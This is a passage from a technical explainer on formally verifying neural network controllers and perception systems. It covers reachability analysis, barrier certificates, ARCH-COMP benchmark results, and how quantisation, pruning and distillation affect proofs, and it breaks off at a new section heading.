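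Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the more extreme ones. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no near-collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it covers only the system with rounded inputs. A developer could round the inputs in the aircraft's own system too, so that the proof would apply to it.

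### Following the loop step by step

Engineers call the physical machine the plant and describe it with equations of motion. In each cycle of the loop, the sensors measure the plant's state, the network computes a command, the brakes or control surfaces carry it out, and the plant moves to a new state. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the state, $h$ for the sensors, $F$ for the network and $w_t$ for disturbances such as wind:

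$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ F(h(s_t)),\ w_t\big)$$

A simulation follows one starting state through this formula. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of them:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a range for each quantity.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that shape, using the bound propagation described earlier.
3. Put the shape and the output bounds into the plant's equations, and enclose every state that could result by the next control step.
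4. Check that the enclosure contains no unsafe state, then repeat from the second step.

The enclosure contains every state the modelled machine can reach, so if it contains no unsafe states, the model is safe for the period covered. If it does contain one, the danger may be real, or the enclosure may be so loose that it includes unsafe states the machine can't reach.

The bounds get looser with each step. Suppose a car follows another and should stay at least 10 metres behind. Let $e$ be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds 10, initially anything from 0 to 8. Once a second, a one-unit network outputs the number of metres by which to close the gap, $\text{ReLU}(0.5e)$, so the new value is $e - \text{ReLU}(0.5e)$. The car halves the excess every second, but interval arithmetic gives much looser bounds.

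| Seconds | True range of $e$ | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | −4 to 8 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | −8 to 8 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | −12 to 8 |

A gap of −12 would mean the cars had collided. The calculation combines the smallest gap with the largest movement, even though the network closes the gap by 4 metres only when the gap is large. The next step then starts from a range that is already too wide.

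Splitting the starting set helps. If the verifier treats 0 to 4 and 4 to 8 separately, neither enclosure falls below −6 in the first three seconds, so the gap stays at least 4 metres. By the fifth second both enclosures reach −10 or lower, so the verifier has to split again. With many state variables, the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable.

Another remedy is to track how the movement depends on the gap, which here gives the exact answer, $0.5e$. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, extend this by merging several control steps into one large network, so that the verifier approximates less often. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines a calculation that runs forwards from the starting states with one that runs backwards from the unsafe states. If the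 resulting sets do not overlap at the time where the two calculations meet, no run leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, and neither calculation has to cover the whole period.

### The cruise control benchmark

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify control loops. In the 2026 category for neural networks, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) applied four tools to 12 benchmarks on the same server.

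One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows down behind other cars. Its network has five layers of 20 units. The inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed. The output is a commanded acceleration $a_c$, updated every 0.1 seconds. Both cars obey the same equations for position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$:

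$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001v^2$$

A dot means a rate of change. The car approaches the commanded acceleration with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is air drag.

The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres with a speed of 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car starts at 10 to 11 metres with a speed of 30 to 30.2 (about 108 km/h), so the initial gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The lead car then brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2. For the next five seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap must satisfy

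$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \ \ge\ 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}$$

where "ego" is the following car. At 30.2 metres per second, the required gap is 52.3 metres.

All four tools proved this: immrax in 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach in 0.5, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and CORA in 3.2. But the property is easy to satisfy. In five seconds the lead car covers about 139 metres, and a following car that held its speed would cover 151. Even with the smallest starting gap, the cars would still be 67 metres apart. The following car would break the rule only after six to seven seconds, so the benchmark ends before the network has to brake. The proof does rule out a network that accelerates hard towards the braking car.

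### What the four tools could settle

In the table, a time on its own means that the tool proved the property. "Refuted" means that it found a violation.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight (3 networks) | 2.4–9.0 s | 2.9–7.1 s | 0.04 s (2 networks) | 0.1–66 s |
| Car steering to a target | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
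| VerticalCAS | Settled, under 1 s | Settled, under 1 s | – | Settled in part, under 1 s |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | Refuted | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum (2 networks) | One refuted, one open | One refuted, one proved in 67 s | – | One refuted, one proved in 825 s |
| Airplane | Refuted | Refuted | – | Refuted |
| Attitude control | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | Unclear | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | Open |
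| Spacecraft docking | Open | – | – | Open |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary network | 412 s | 135 s | – | Open |
| Same robot, network trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Open | Open | – | – |

CROWN-Reach, which builds on alpha-beta-CROWN, settled ten of the 12 benchmarks, CORA nine and JuliaReach seven. No tool settled the docking or the balancing pole. The balancing network updates its command 50 times a second and the property covers ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA proved the balancing property in 227 seconds after shrinking the range of each starting value to 40%. On the robot benchmark, training the network for robustness cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3.

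"Unclear" means the competition report is inconsistent. Its results table lists immrax as refuting the attitude control property, but its text describes a proof.

None of the networks has more than about a thousand units or more than 12 inputs, whereas the VNN-COMP tools proved some properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability the central obstacle in verifying control loops. The tools improved little from 2025 to 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and the returning tools settled essentially the same problems in 2026, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

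### VerticalCAS and the pilot's response

VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance system based on ACAS X that advises the pilot to climb or descend rather than turn. It has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advice, and gives new advice every second. In the benchmark, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending at one of four speeds. The two aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. For the first ten seconds, the height difference must stay above 100 feet.

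The pilot may respond to most advice with any acceleration within a range. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed two cases, one where the pilot always picks the middle of the range and one where the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
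| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks pass or fail depending on the pilot, so studying the networks alone could not show whether the system meets the requirement. The failures at higher speeds are not evidence against the networks, because no advice could have met the requirement. The benchmark limits upward acceleration to a third of gravity. A pilot who starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upward at this limit will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. These failures are also not near-collisions, because the requirement concerns only height and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally.

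### Covering unlimited time

A proof for five seconds does not cover the sixth, and extending the calculation makes the enclosure looser. A barrier certificate avoids the step-by-step calculation. It is a function $B$ of the machine's state that meets three conditions:

- $B(s) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(s) \le 0$, then $B(s') \le 0$ for every state $s'$ that can follow $s$.

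The machine starts where $B$ is at most 0 and no step can take it to where $B$ is positive, so it never becomes unsafe. In the two-car example, $B(e) = -e$ works. The starting values of $e$ are at least 0, and a collision requires $e \le -10$. If $e$ is at least 0, so is its next value, $0.5e$. This argument covers unlimited time, whereas interval arithmetic failed after three seconds.

For a car approaching an obstacle, a natural choice for $B$ is the stopping distance minus the distance left. The third condition then requires the network to brake hard enough whenever there is little distance to spare. A verifier can check this for a single step, but only after someone has found a suitable function. Such a function is hard to find for a machine with a dozen state variables, and failing to find one does not show that the machine is unsafe.

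*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of argument for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. If the concentration $c$ is within the safe limit before a dose, then $c$ plus the highest concentration the dose can add must also be within the limit. A neural network verifier checked this property for one dose, and a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, extended it to any number of doses. The verifier is suited to analysing the network, and the proof assistant is suited to reasoning about time and the exponential equations of the drug's absorption. The result still depends on a model that treats the body as a single volume.

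### Putting a camera in the loop

The controllers described so far receive distances and speeds as numbers. When a network has to estimate these from images, the loop also includes the function $h$ that turns a physical state into an image, and nobody has an exact formula for $h$ when the images come from a camera on a street.

Engineers can avoid modelling the camera images in the proof by assuming a limit on the perception error. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes fully once its estimated distance to an obstacle is 30 metres or less. With a deceleration of 7.9 metres per second squared, it needs 25.3 metres to stop. If the estimate is never more than 3 metres too high, the real distance is at least 27 metres when the estimate reaches 30. At 20 images a second, the car may travel another metre before the next image, which still leaves 26 metres to stop. With an error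 of 5 metres, the car would not stop in time.

The verifier then only has to consider a range of distances, and the perception network can be any size. The assumption even covers an estimate that is 3 metres too high in every image. But the proof needs a maximum error, and tests usually yield averages or percentiles. A limit on distance errors also doesn't cover an obstacle that the network misses completely. Engineers need a further assumption for missed obstacles, such as SMIRK's target of at most one miss in five images. They also need a runtime monitor to check these assumptions on the road as far as possible.

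The alternative is to model the camera. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates limits for each pixel from how objects move and turn in the scene, and demonstrates this on simple control tasks. For road scenes, researchers use image generators like the one in *Generate and Verify*, but here the verifier also analyses the controller and the physics.

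Cai and colleagues created a braking benchmark of this kind. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and has to stop before hitting it. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and, for greyscale images, could not determine whether 38% of the cells were safe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, classified all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Backward analysis supplied more than half of the proofs.

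Most of the collisions would happen even with a perfect controller in place of the network. At full braking, the modelled car needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, and in about 31% of the starting states it is already too close to avoid a collision.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new image generator with one adjustable condition, the height of the sun. Within 550 hours, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. Nearly all the remaining cells were still unanalysed. A perception network of the type they used misjudges distance by 0.38 metres on average, so the car can be provably safe in the model even though the network is often slightly wrong.

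These proofs cover the generated images, and the generator is not very accurate. Its colour images have a root-mean-square difference from the driving simulator's images of about 12% of the brightness range, or 30 levels out of 255. That is nearly four times the 8 levels in the earlier example of local robustness. The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and the simulator itself simplifies a real street. A manufacturer could use such results to find dangerous starting conditions, but they are weak evidence that a real car would stop.

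Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured where the looseness comes from in a similar braking system. On average, 78% came from the image generator and the controller that reads its images, and the rest came from the physics. Improving how the analysis handles images would therefore help more than improving how it handles the car's motion.

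### Whether the model matches the world

The most serious objection to all these proofs is that they apply to equations rather than to the physical system. The braking proofs of Akinwande and colleagues assume that full braking always produces the same deceleration, so they do not cover the wet road from the start of this section. Even small modelling choices can change the result. Three ARCH-COMP tools proved the single pendulum property with a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but Immrax found a violation using a model in which the network adjusts the command continuously.

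One response is to include the uncertainty in the model. The verifier receives a range of decelerations instead of a fixed one and has to prove safety for every value in it. Geng and colleagues used ranges for braking strength, distance and speed. Their best method left 56% of the resulting combinations undecided after 800 seconds, although the proof had to cover only two seconds of driving.

An assessor also has to check whether a proof allows a disturbance to vary within its range during a run. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark of a car steering to a target, an unknown disturbance of up to 0.0001 affects the car's acceleration. JuliaReach treated it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run, as gusts of wind do.

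Recorded runs can show whether the ranges are wide enough. Engineers take each recorded state and command, calculate which states the model allows next, and check whether the recorded next state is among them. If the car's deceleration was once 0.4 metres per second squared below the model's minimum, they widen the range and repeat the proof. Wider ranges make the proof harder. Recordings from dry roads provide no information about ice. This check is less advanced for camera models. Geng and colleagues leave to future work a statistical limit on how much the modelled and real loops differ.

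Other road users are harder to model than brakes. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car always brakes with a command of −2. If the command were −8, the lead car would stop within 80 metres, and a following car that held its speed would be 7 metres behind it after five seconds, compared with 67 metres at −2. Engineers could use the verifier to check every command from −8 to 0. But a provable requirement has to exclude some behaviour, because no car can avoid a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead of it. The manufacturer then needs evidence of how often people behave in the excluded ways.

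## Shrinking a network to fit the hardware

The fourth claim is that the deployed network behaves as the verified one did. Developers change most networks between training and installation. They store the numbers with fewer bits, remove weights, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one. Each change produces a different function, so a proof about the original network does not automatically cover the installed one.

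### Memory, energy and time

The electronic rear-view mirror described in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Eramo, Fanni and colleagues, 2022) has four cameras, each delivering up to 60 images a second at 1920 by 1080 pixels. Together they produce up to about 500 million pixels a second, which the car's own computer has to process without delay.

Car computers are built for low-precision arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, which is designed for 8-bit networks. Its chip has two accelerators, each with 9,216 multipliers for 8-bit integers and 32 megabytes of memory. The pedestrian detector's 32-bit weights would take up 28 of those megabytes, leaving little room for images and intermediate results. The multipliers also don't accept 32-bit floating-point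 numbers, so developers must convert the network to 8-bit integers.

The STM32H743 is a fast microcontroller, but it has only 2 megabytes of permanent memory and 1 megabyte of working memory. Even the 8-bit detector, at 7 megabytes, would not fit unless its developers removed most of its weights.

Low precision also saves energy. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 3.7 picojoules on an older generation of chip, compared with 0.2 for two 8-bit integers. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than either multiplication, and also takes time, so fetching fewer and shorter numbers saves both.

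### How compression works

Quantisation replaces each number $w$ with an integer $q$ from a limited range. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the usual formula:

$$q = \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(w/s) + z;\ q_{\min},\, q_{\max}\big), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z)$$

The scale $s$ is the gap between neighbouring representable values. The zero point $z$ is the integer that represents zero. Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. $\hat{w}$ is the value the integer represents.

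Suppose the scale $s$ is 0.01, the zero point $z$ is 60 and the integers run from 0 to 255, so the format covers values from −0.60 to 1.95. A weight of 0.083 becomes $\text{round}(8.3) + 60 = 68$, which represents 0.08. The error is 0.003, and the error from rounding is at most half the scale, or 0.005. But a weight of 2.40 would become 300, which the format clips to 255. That represents 1.95, so the error is 0.45. Developers sometimes accept clipping a few extreme values because a narrower range allows a finer scale.

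The computer also quantises the results passed from layer to layer. Multiplying two 8-bit integers gives a 16-bit product, and the sum of a thousand such products can need 26 bits, so chips usually add them up in 32 bits. The program then rounds and clips the sum to 8 bits for the next layer. Developers usually choose the ranges for these results by running sample images through the network. An unusual image can produce values outside the ranges, and clipping them then causes much larger errors than the developers saw with the samples.

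Developers can quantise a finished network, or imitate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

Pruning removes weights or whole units. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes it as finding the most accurate network that stays within a given budget. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, which saves computing time only if the chip can skip zeros. Removing a whole unit makes the layer smaller on any chip. Developers often retrain the remaining weights afterwards, which changes them too.

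Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the scores of a large one, the teacher. In its simplest form, the training program looks for the student $G$ that minimises the average squared difference from the teacher $F$ over $N$ training inputs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(G(x_i) - F(x_i)\big)^2$$

The student can have a completely different structure from the teacher. Nvidia and XPeng plan to train smaller driving models in roughly this way. But the student's outputs can be close to the teacher's on average across the training inputs and still differ greatly on one of them, or on an input outside the training data. Similarly, one ACAS Xu network violated property 8 by giving a different output from the lookup table it imitates.

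### When a proof carries over

The network from the worked proof shows how much damage a single change can do. It computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.5$$

for inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is always at least 0.5. The property to preserve is that $y$ stays above 0.

Suppose a developer prunes the weight from $x_1$ to the first hidden unit. The first term becomes $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, and at the input (1, 0) the output is $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. The property fails wherever $x_1 \ge 2x_2 + 0.5$, a triangle that covers 1/16 of the input square. Ten random tests would miss it about half the time. If the developer removes any one of the other three hidden weights instead, the lowest output is still 0.5. All four weights have the same size, so the common method of pruning the smallest weights would not distinguish the harmful removal from the harmless ones.

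When quantisation changes the weights only slightly, its effect on the output is easier to bound. Suppose it changes each hidden weight by at most $d$. The inputs are at most 1, so each unit's sum changes by at most $2d$. A ReLU never enlarges a change, and the output combines two units, so $y$ changes by at most $4d$. The margin is 0.5, so the property still holds if $4d < 0.5$, or $d < 0.125$.

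The same reasoning works for any two networks. If $F$ meets its specification on the input set $X$ with margin $m$, then $G$ meets it too, provided that

$$\max_{x \in X} |F(x) - G(x)| < m$$

In the earlier pedestrian example, the proof did not carry over because quantisation moved some scores by 0.010, more than the margin of 0.003. In a network that picks the class with the highest score, quantisation could lower that score and raise another by the same amount. The gap between the two must therefore be more than twice the largest change in any score.

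The rule is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked network, the output can move by the full $4d$ only at the input (1, 1), where $y$ is 2.5, far from violating the property. Along the edge where $y$ is 0.5, the output moves by at most $2d$, and the property holds for any $d$ below 0.25. The rule also gives no guarantee for the three harmless removals, because each changes a weight by 1. When a compressed network fails this test, engineers still have to find out whether it breaks the specification.

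### Average accuracy and rare errors

Developers usually judge compression by accuracy on a test set, which often falls only slightly. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) looked instead at individual errors in classifiers trained on pictures of clothing. They found that errors from quantisation were rare and hard to predict, but very significant when they occurred.

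Their measurements help explain why such errors are rare. To apply a ReLU, a computer only has to determine whether a sum is positive. In the convolutional layers of one network, which apply small filters across the image, the leading 8-bit part of the number was enough to decide 99.6% of 5.29 million comparisons. Low precision is risky when a sum is close to zero or two classes have nearly equal scores. These results come from work in progress on small images, so they are better evidence for why errors are rare than for how often a car's detector would make them.

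An average can also hide which people a compressed network misses. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images of pedestrians, including 100 wheelchair users. The original detector misses 700 people, 10 of them in wheelchairs. The compressed one misses 710, 40 of them in wheelchairs. The overall miss rate rises from 7.0% to 7.1%, but the rate for wheelchair users rises from 10% to 40%. Sara Hooker and colleagues reported a milder form of this pattern in 2019. Pruned image classifiers kept almost the same overall accuracy but did much worse on a small subset of images, often unusual ones. They were also more sensitive to noise and blur. A manufacturer should therefore count, for each kind of pedestrian, the images on which the original and compressed networks disagree.

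Compressing a network can also change its robustness. Henzinger, Lechner and Mirco Giacobbe built a network that meets or violates its specification depending on the number of bits used to run it. Henzinger and colleagues later reported the same effect in networks that weren't designed to show it. Test accuracy would not reveal a loss of robustness, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to prove properties of the compressed network itself or prove a limit on how far it can differ from the original.

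### Verifying the compressed network directly

The most direct way to get a guarantee is to verify the compressed network and ignore the original. Any standard verifier accepts a pruned or distilled network with ordinary ReLU units, so this requires no new method.

Quantised networks are harder for standard verifiers to check. An ordinary ReLU can be split into two cases, but rounding turns its slope into a staircase with up to 256 flat steps for an 8-bit unit, and splitting every unit into that many cases is infeasible.

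One way to handle the staircase is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. The rounded value of $v$ is a whole number $n$ with $v - 0.5 \le n \le v + 0.5$, and yes-or-no variables describe the clipping. Another is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. An SMT solver can represent each number by its bits and reproduce the chip's integer arithmetic exactly. Both approaches can settle every question given enough time, but Debbas and colleagues note that they scale poorly.

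Henzinger and colleagues made the SMT approach much faster. They first calculated the range of values each unit could take, then deleted the branches of the staircase formula that could never occur. They also gave each variable only as many bits as it needed, and reused multiplications. They tested the method on a 52,650-parameter network that reads handwritten digits using 6-bit arithmetic, checking whether small changes to the pixels would leave its answer the same.

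| Largest change per pixel | Solved with the earlier encoding | Solved with the new encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for a solved problem fell from 2,798 to 5 seconds. Deleting the impossible branches contributed most of the gain. Without that step, the solver settled only 22.5% of all problems instead of 81.3%. The pedestrian detector has more than a hundred times as many parameters as this network and processes far larger images.

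People often cite a theorem from the same paper as proof that quantisation makes verification harder. The theorem is that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying ordinary ReLU networks.

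Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that the theorem applies more narrowly. If the specification consists of linear conditions, such as a score of at least 0.500, verification is NP-complete with or without quantisation. Even with conditions on individual bits, it remains NP-complete for a network already stored in a given format. The jump to PSPACE requires both conditions on individual bits and a bit width that is part of the problem's input. A width of a million bits takes only seven digits to write down, and the proof by Henzinger and colleagues relies on numbers of such length, which an 8-bit detector does not have. In theory, then, quantisation makes the worst case neither harder nor easier. The large gap between what verifiers can do for quantised and for ordinary networks is mostly due to their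 methods, which researchers can improve.

Binarised networks, whose weights and intermediate results are all +1 or −1, are an extreme case. A unit's sum is the number of inputs whose sign matches their weight minus the number whose sign does not, so the unit outputs +1 if enough inputs match. This is a logical condition, so a logic solver can handle the whole network. But binarised networks are uncommon in practice, and the method does not extend to 8-bit networks.

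Engineers who have already verified the original network can reuse part of that work. Of the two cases in the proof for the worked network, the proof for $x_1 \le x_2$ still holds after the harmful removal, because $y = x_2 + 0.5$ in that case. Only the case $x_1 \ge x_2$ needs a new analysis, which finds the violation. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) automates this reuse for pruned and quantised networks. For each case in the original proof, it stores the smallest combination of active and inactive units that rules out a violation, then checks whether that combination still rules one out in the compressed network. In tests on ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers, many of these combinations remained valid, which made verification much faster.

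### Bounding the difference between two networks

The alternative is to prove a limit on $|F(x) - G(x)|$ and compare it with the margin. This is useful when several properties of the original network have been proved, because one limit may be enough to show that the smaller network keeps them all.

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges gives a poor bound on the difference, because the calculation doesn't account for both networks receiving the same input. Interval arithmetic puts the output of the worked network between −0.5 and 2.5. If $G$ is an exact copy of $F$, subtracting the two ranges puts the difference between −3 and 3, although the true difference is always 0.

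Differential verification follows the difference itself from layer to layer. Let $W$ and $W'$ be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and $h$ and $h'$ the values that enter it. Then

$$Wh - W'h' = (W - W')\,h + W'(h - h')$$

The first term comes from the change in this layer's weights, and the second passes on the difference from earlier layers. Both terms are zero for identical networks, so the bound is 0. The same reasoning gave the limit of $4d$ for the network in the worked example.

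*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool built on this principle, and tests it on pruned networks. The paper compares it with alpha-beta-CROWN, which was run on each pair of networks combined into one. VeryDiff proved that the scores stayed within the required limit in 150 problems on ACAS Xu networks, compared with 121 for alpha-beta-CROWN, and in 352 problems on digit classifiers, compared with 175. However, alpha-beta-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit problems (110 against 62), so a developer would benefit from running both.

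The advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights, and Teuber and colleagues warn that larger weight differences may reduce it. A distilled student may have no unit that corresponds to a given unit of its teacher, so $W - W'$ has no useful meaning. Engineers can still compare the two by combining them into one network, but that brings back much of the looseness. For a distilled detector, verifying the student directly is usually better.

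For classifiers, the natural requirement is that both networks always choose the same class. Over a large set of inputs this is almost never true, because even slight pruning moves the boundary between classes a little. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. Classifiers often convert scores into confidences that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. If the winning class has a confidence of at least $\delta$, its score leads every other score by at least

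$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

When a network picks a class with a confidence of 0.9, that class's score is at least 2.2 higher than any other. If compression changes every score by less than 1.1, the compressed network picks the same class for every such input. On networks that classify sprays of particles for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the verifier VeryDiff proved 77 such agreements, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18.

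This requirement suits a safety argument only if the original network's confidence is trustworthy. If the original detector is 95% confident that a pedestrian is a traffic cone, a compressed version that meets the requirement will repeat the mistake. The guarantee also excludes inputs on which the original has low confidence. For a pedestrian detector, these may include people in grey coats at dusk, where compression is most likely to change the answer.

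For quantised networks, Debbas and colleagues bounded the difference around a single test input on ten of the ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. Each figure below is the width of the range that provably contains the difference, averaged over the networks, bit-widths and five scores.

| Largest change in each input | Width from the new method | Width from an earlier differential method |
|---|---|---|
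| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.074 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Each calculation took less than a second. If a width of 1.4 means a difference between −0.7 and 0.7, the advice is guaranteed to stay the same only where the best score leads by more than 1.4. The widths in the hundreds are useless, and they come mostly from the analysis rather than quantisation. At a change of 0.074, the new method's bounds hardly differed between 6 and 10 bits, although rounding to 10 bits is much finer. The new method analyses the two networks separately and then subtracts, so it has the weakness described above. A developer could divide the inputs into many small regions and bound each one, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs.

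A third option is to accept a limit that holds for most inputs rather than all. Li and colleagues' tool, SimCert, calculates how much of an input set stays within the limit. It replaces pruned units with zeros so that the layers of both networks line up again, then derives straight-line bounds on the difference. It converts these bounds into a probability using Bernstein's inequality, a theorem that gives tighter results for quantities that vary little. Li and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 units, or roughly 20 million weights, pruned by 1% to 15%. With 10% pruned, the worst-case method could guarantee the limit when 30 randomly chosen pixels changed by up to 0.30 of their full range. Requiring the limit to hold for only 99.99% of the changed images raised this to 0.35.

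The gain is modest compared with what an assessor has to give up. At 30 frames a second, 0.01% of frames is one every five and a half minutes. The percentage also depends on the pixels varying independently and evenly within the set, which they don't do in real camera images. If the excluded images are the ones with glare on the lens, they may come in long runs.

### Compressing within a limit

Developers who know the margin in advance can also choose a number of bits that guarantees the output stays within it. In a network shaped like the worked example, rounding to a grid with spacing $s$ moves each weight by at most $s/2$, so the output moves by at most $2s$. A margin of 0.5 then allows any spacing below 0.25. Sixteen evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, which fit in 4 bits, are 0.133 apart and therefore safe, while eight values, which fit in 3 bits, are 0.286 apart and come with no guarantee.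 A real design would also have to allow for rounding between layers. Kushner and colleagues point to tools that choose a separate width for each layer with a provable limit on the error, but these assume a fixed range of inputs and fixed operating conditions.

Another option is to run a verifier after each compression step and undo any step that breaks the property. For the worked network, this procedure would reject removing the weight from $x_1$ to the first unit but accept removing the other three, even all together. The result would be $y = x_1 + 0.5$, which satisfies the property but no longer depends on $x_2$, so the output at (0, 1) would drop from 1.5 to 0.5. Removing all four hidden weights would also satisfy the property, because the network would then output 0.5 for every input.

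The verifier checks only the properties in the specification, so compression can degrade any others. Developers who use this method therefore need separate limits on the loss of accuracy, both overall and for each group of pedestrians. They also cannot apply it to networks too large for their verifier.

| Work | Approach | Networks | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | SMT on the quantised network | 52,650 parameters, 6 bits | Same digit after small pixel changes |
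| Li and Li | Reuse of the original proof | ACAS Xu (13,000 parameters) and digit classifiers | The property proved for the original |
| Debbas and colleagues | Bound on the difference | ACAS Xu, 6 to 10 bits | Limited change in each score |
| Teuber and colleagues | Bound on the difference | Pruned ACAS Xu, digit and particle classifiers | Limited change, or same class where the original is confident |
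| Li and colleagues | Bound for most inputs | About 20 million weights, up to 15% pruned | Limited change for 99.99% of a set |

The last network is larger than the pedestrian detector, but its images are only 32 by 32 pixels and only 30 of those pixels change.

### Whether smaller networks are easier to verify

In 2022, Eramo and colleagues hoped that compressing a network would also make it easier to verify. The object detector they wanted for the rear-view mirror had 109 convolutional layers, whereas the networks in the previous year's verification competition had 11. They planned to prune or quantise the detector until verifiers could handle it.

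Pruning can work this way. If a developer removes the weight from $x_1$ to the second unit of the worked network, that unit's sum becomes $-x_2$, which is never positive. Interval arithmetic alone then proves the property, as it did when training switched the same unit off. Removing whole units is more reliable because it leaves fewer units to split on, while removing scattered weights may leave as many undecided units as before.

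Quantisation reduces the memory a network needs but not the number of its units, and it replaces the simple bend in each unit's response with a staircase. It also clips each unit's output at a maximum, which helps verification because bounds cannot keep growing from layer to layer. Results so far suggest that the staircase hinders verification more than the clipping helps. Exact methods have handled quantised networks with tens of thousands of parameters, while standard verifiers have handled an ordinary network with 138 million.

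In the 2026 competition, verifiers refuted most of the robustness properties of the traffic sign networks, whose weights are +1 or −1, and proved none. These results are a reason for caution about extreme compression. A small network may well be quicker to verify, but verification can show that it lacks the required property.

Engineers should therefore verify the network in its final compressed form whenever a verifier can handle it. The margin then has to cover only any errors that the car's chip and software add, and not those from compression as well.

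## Running the network on real arithmetic and real chips

The fourth claim can still fail after engineers have verified the pedestrian detector in its final, compressed form, because the verifier analyses a formula rather than the program that runs in the car. Even with identical weights, the program may round differently from the formula, finish too late, or read a weight that a hardware fault has changed.

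### Why the order of additions matters

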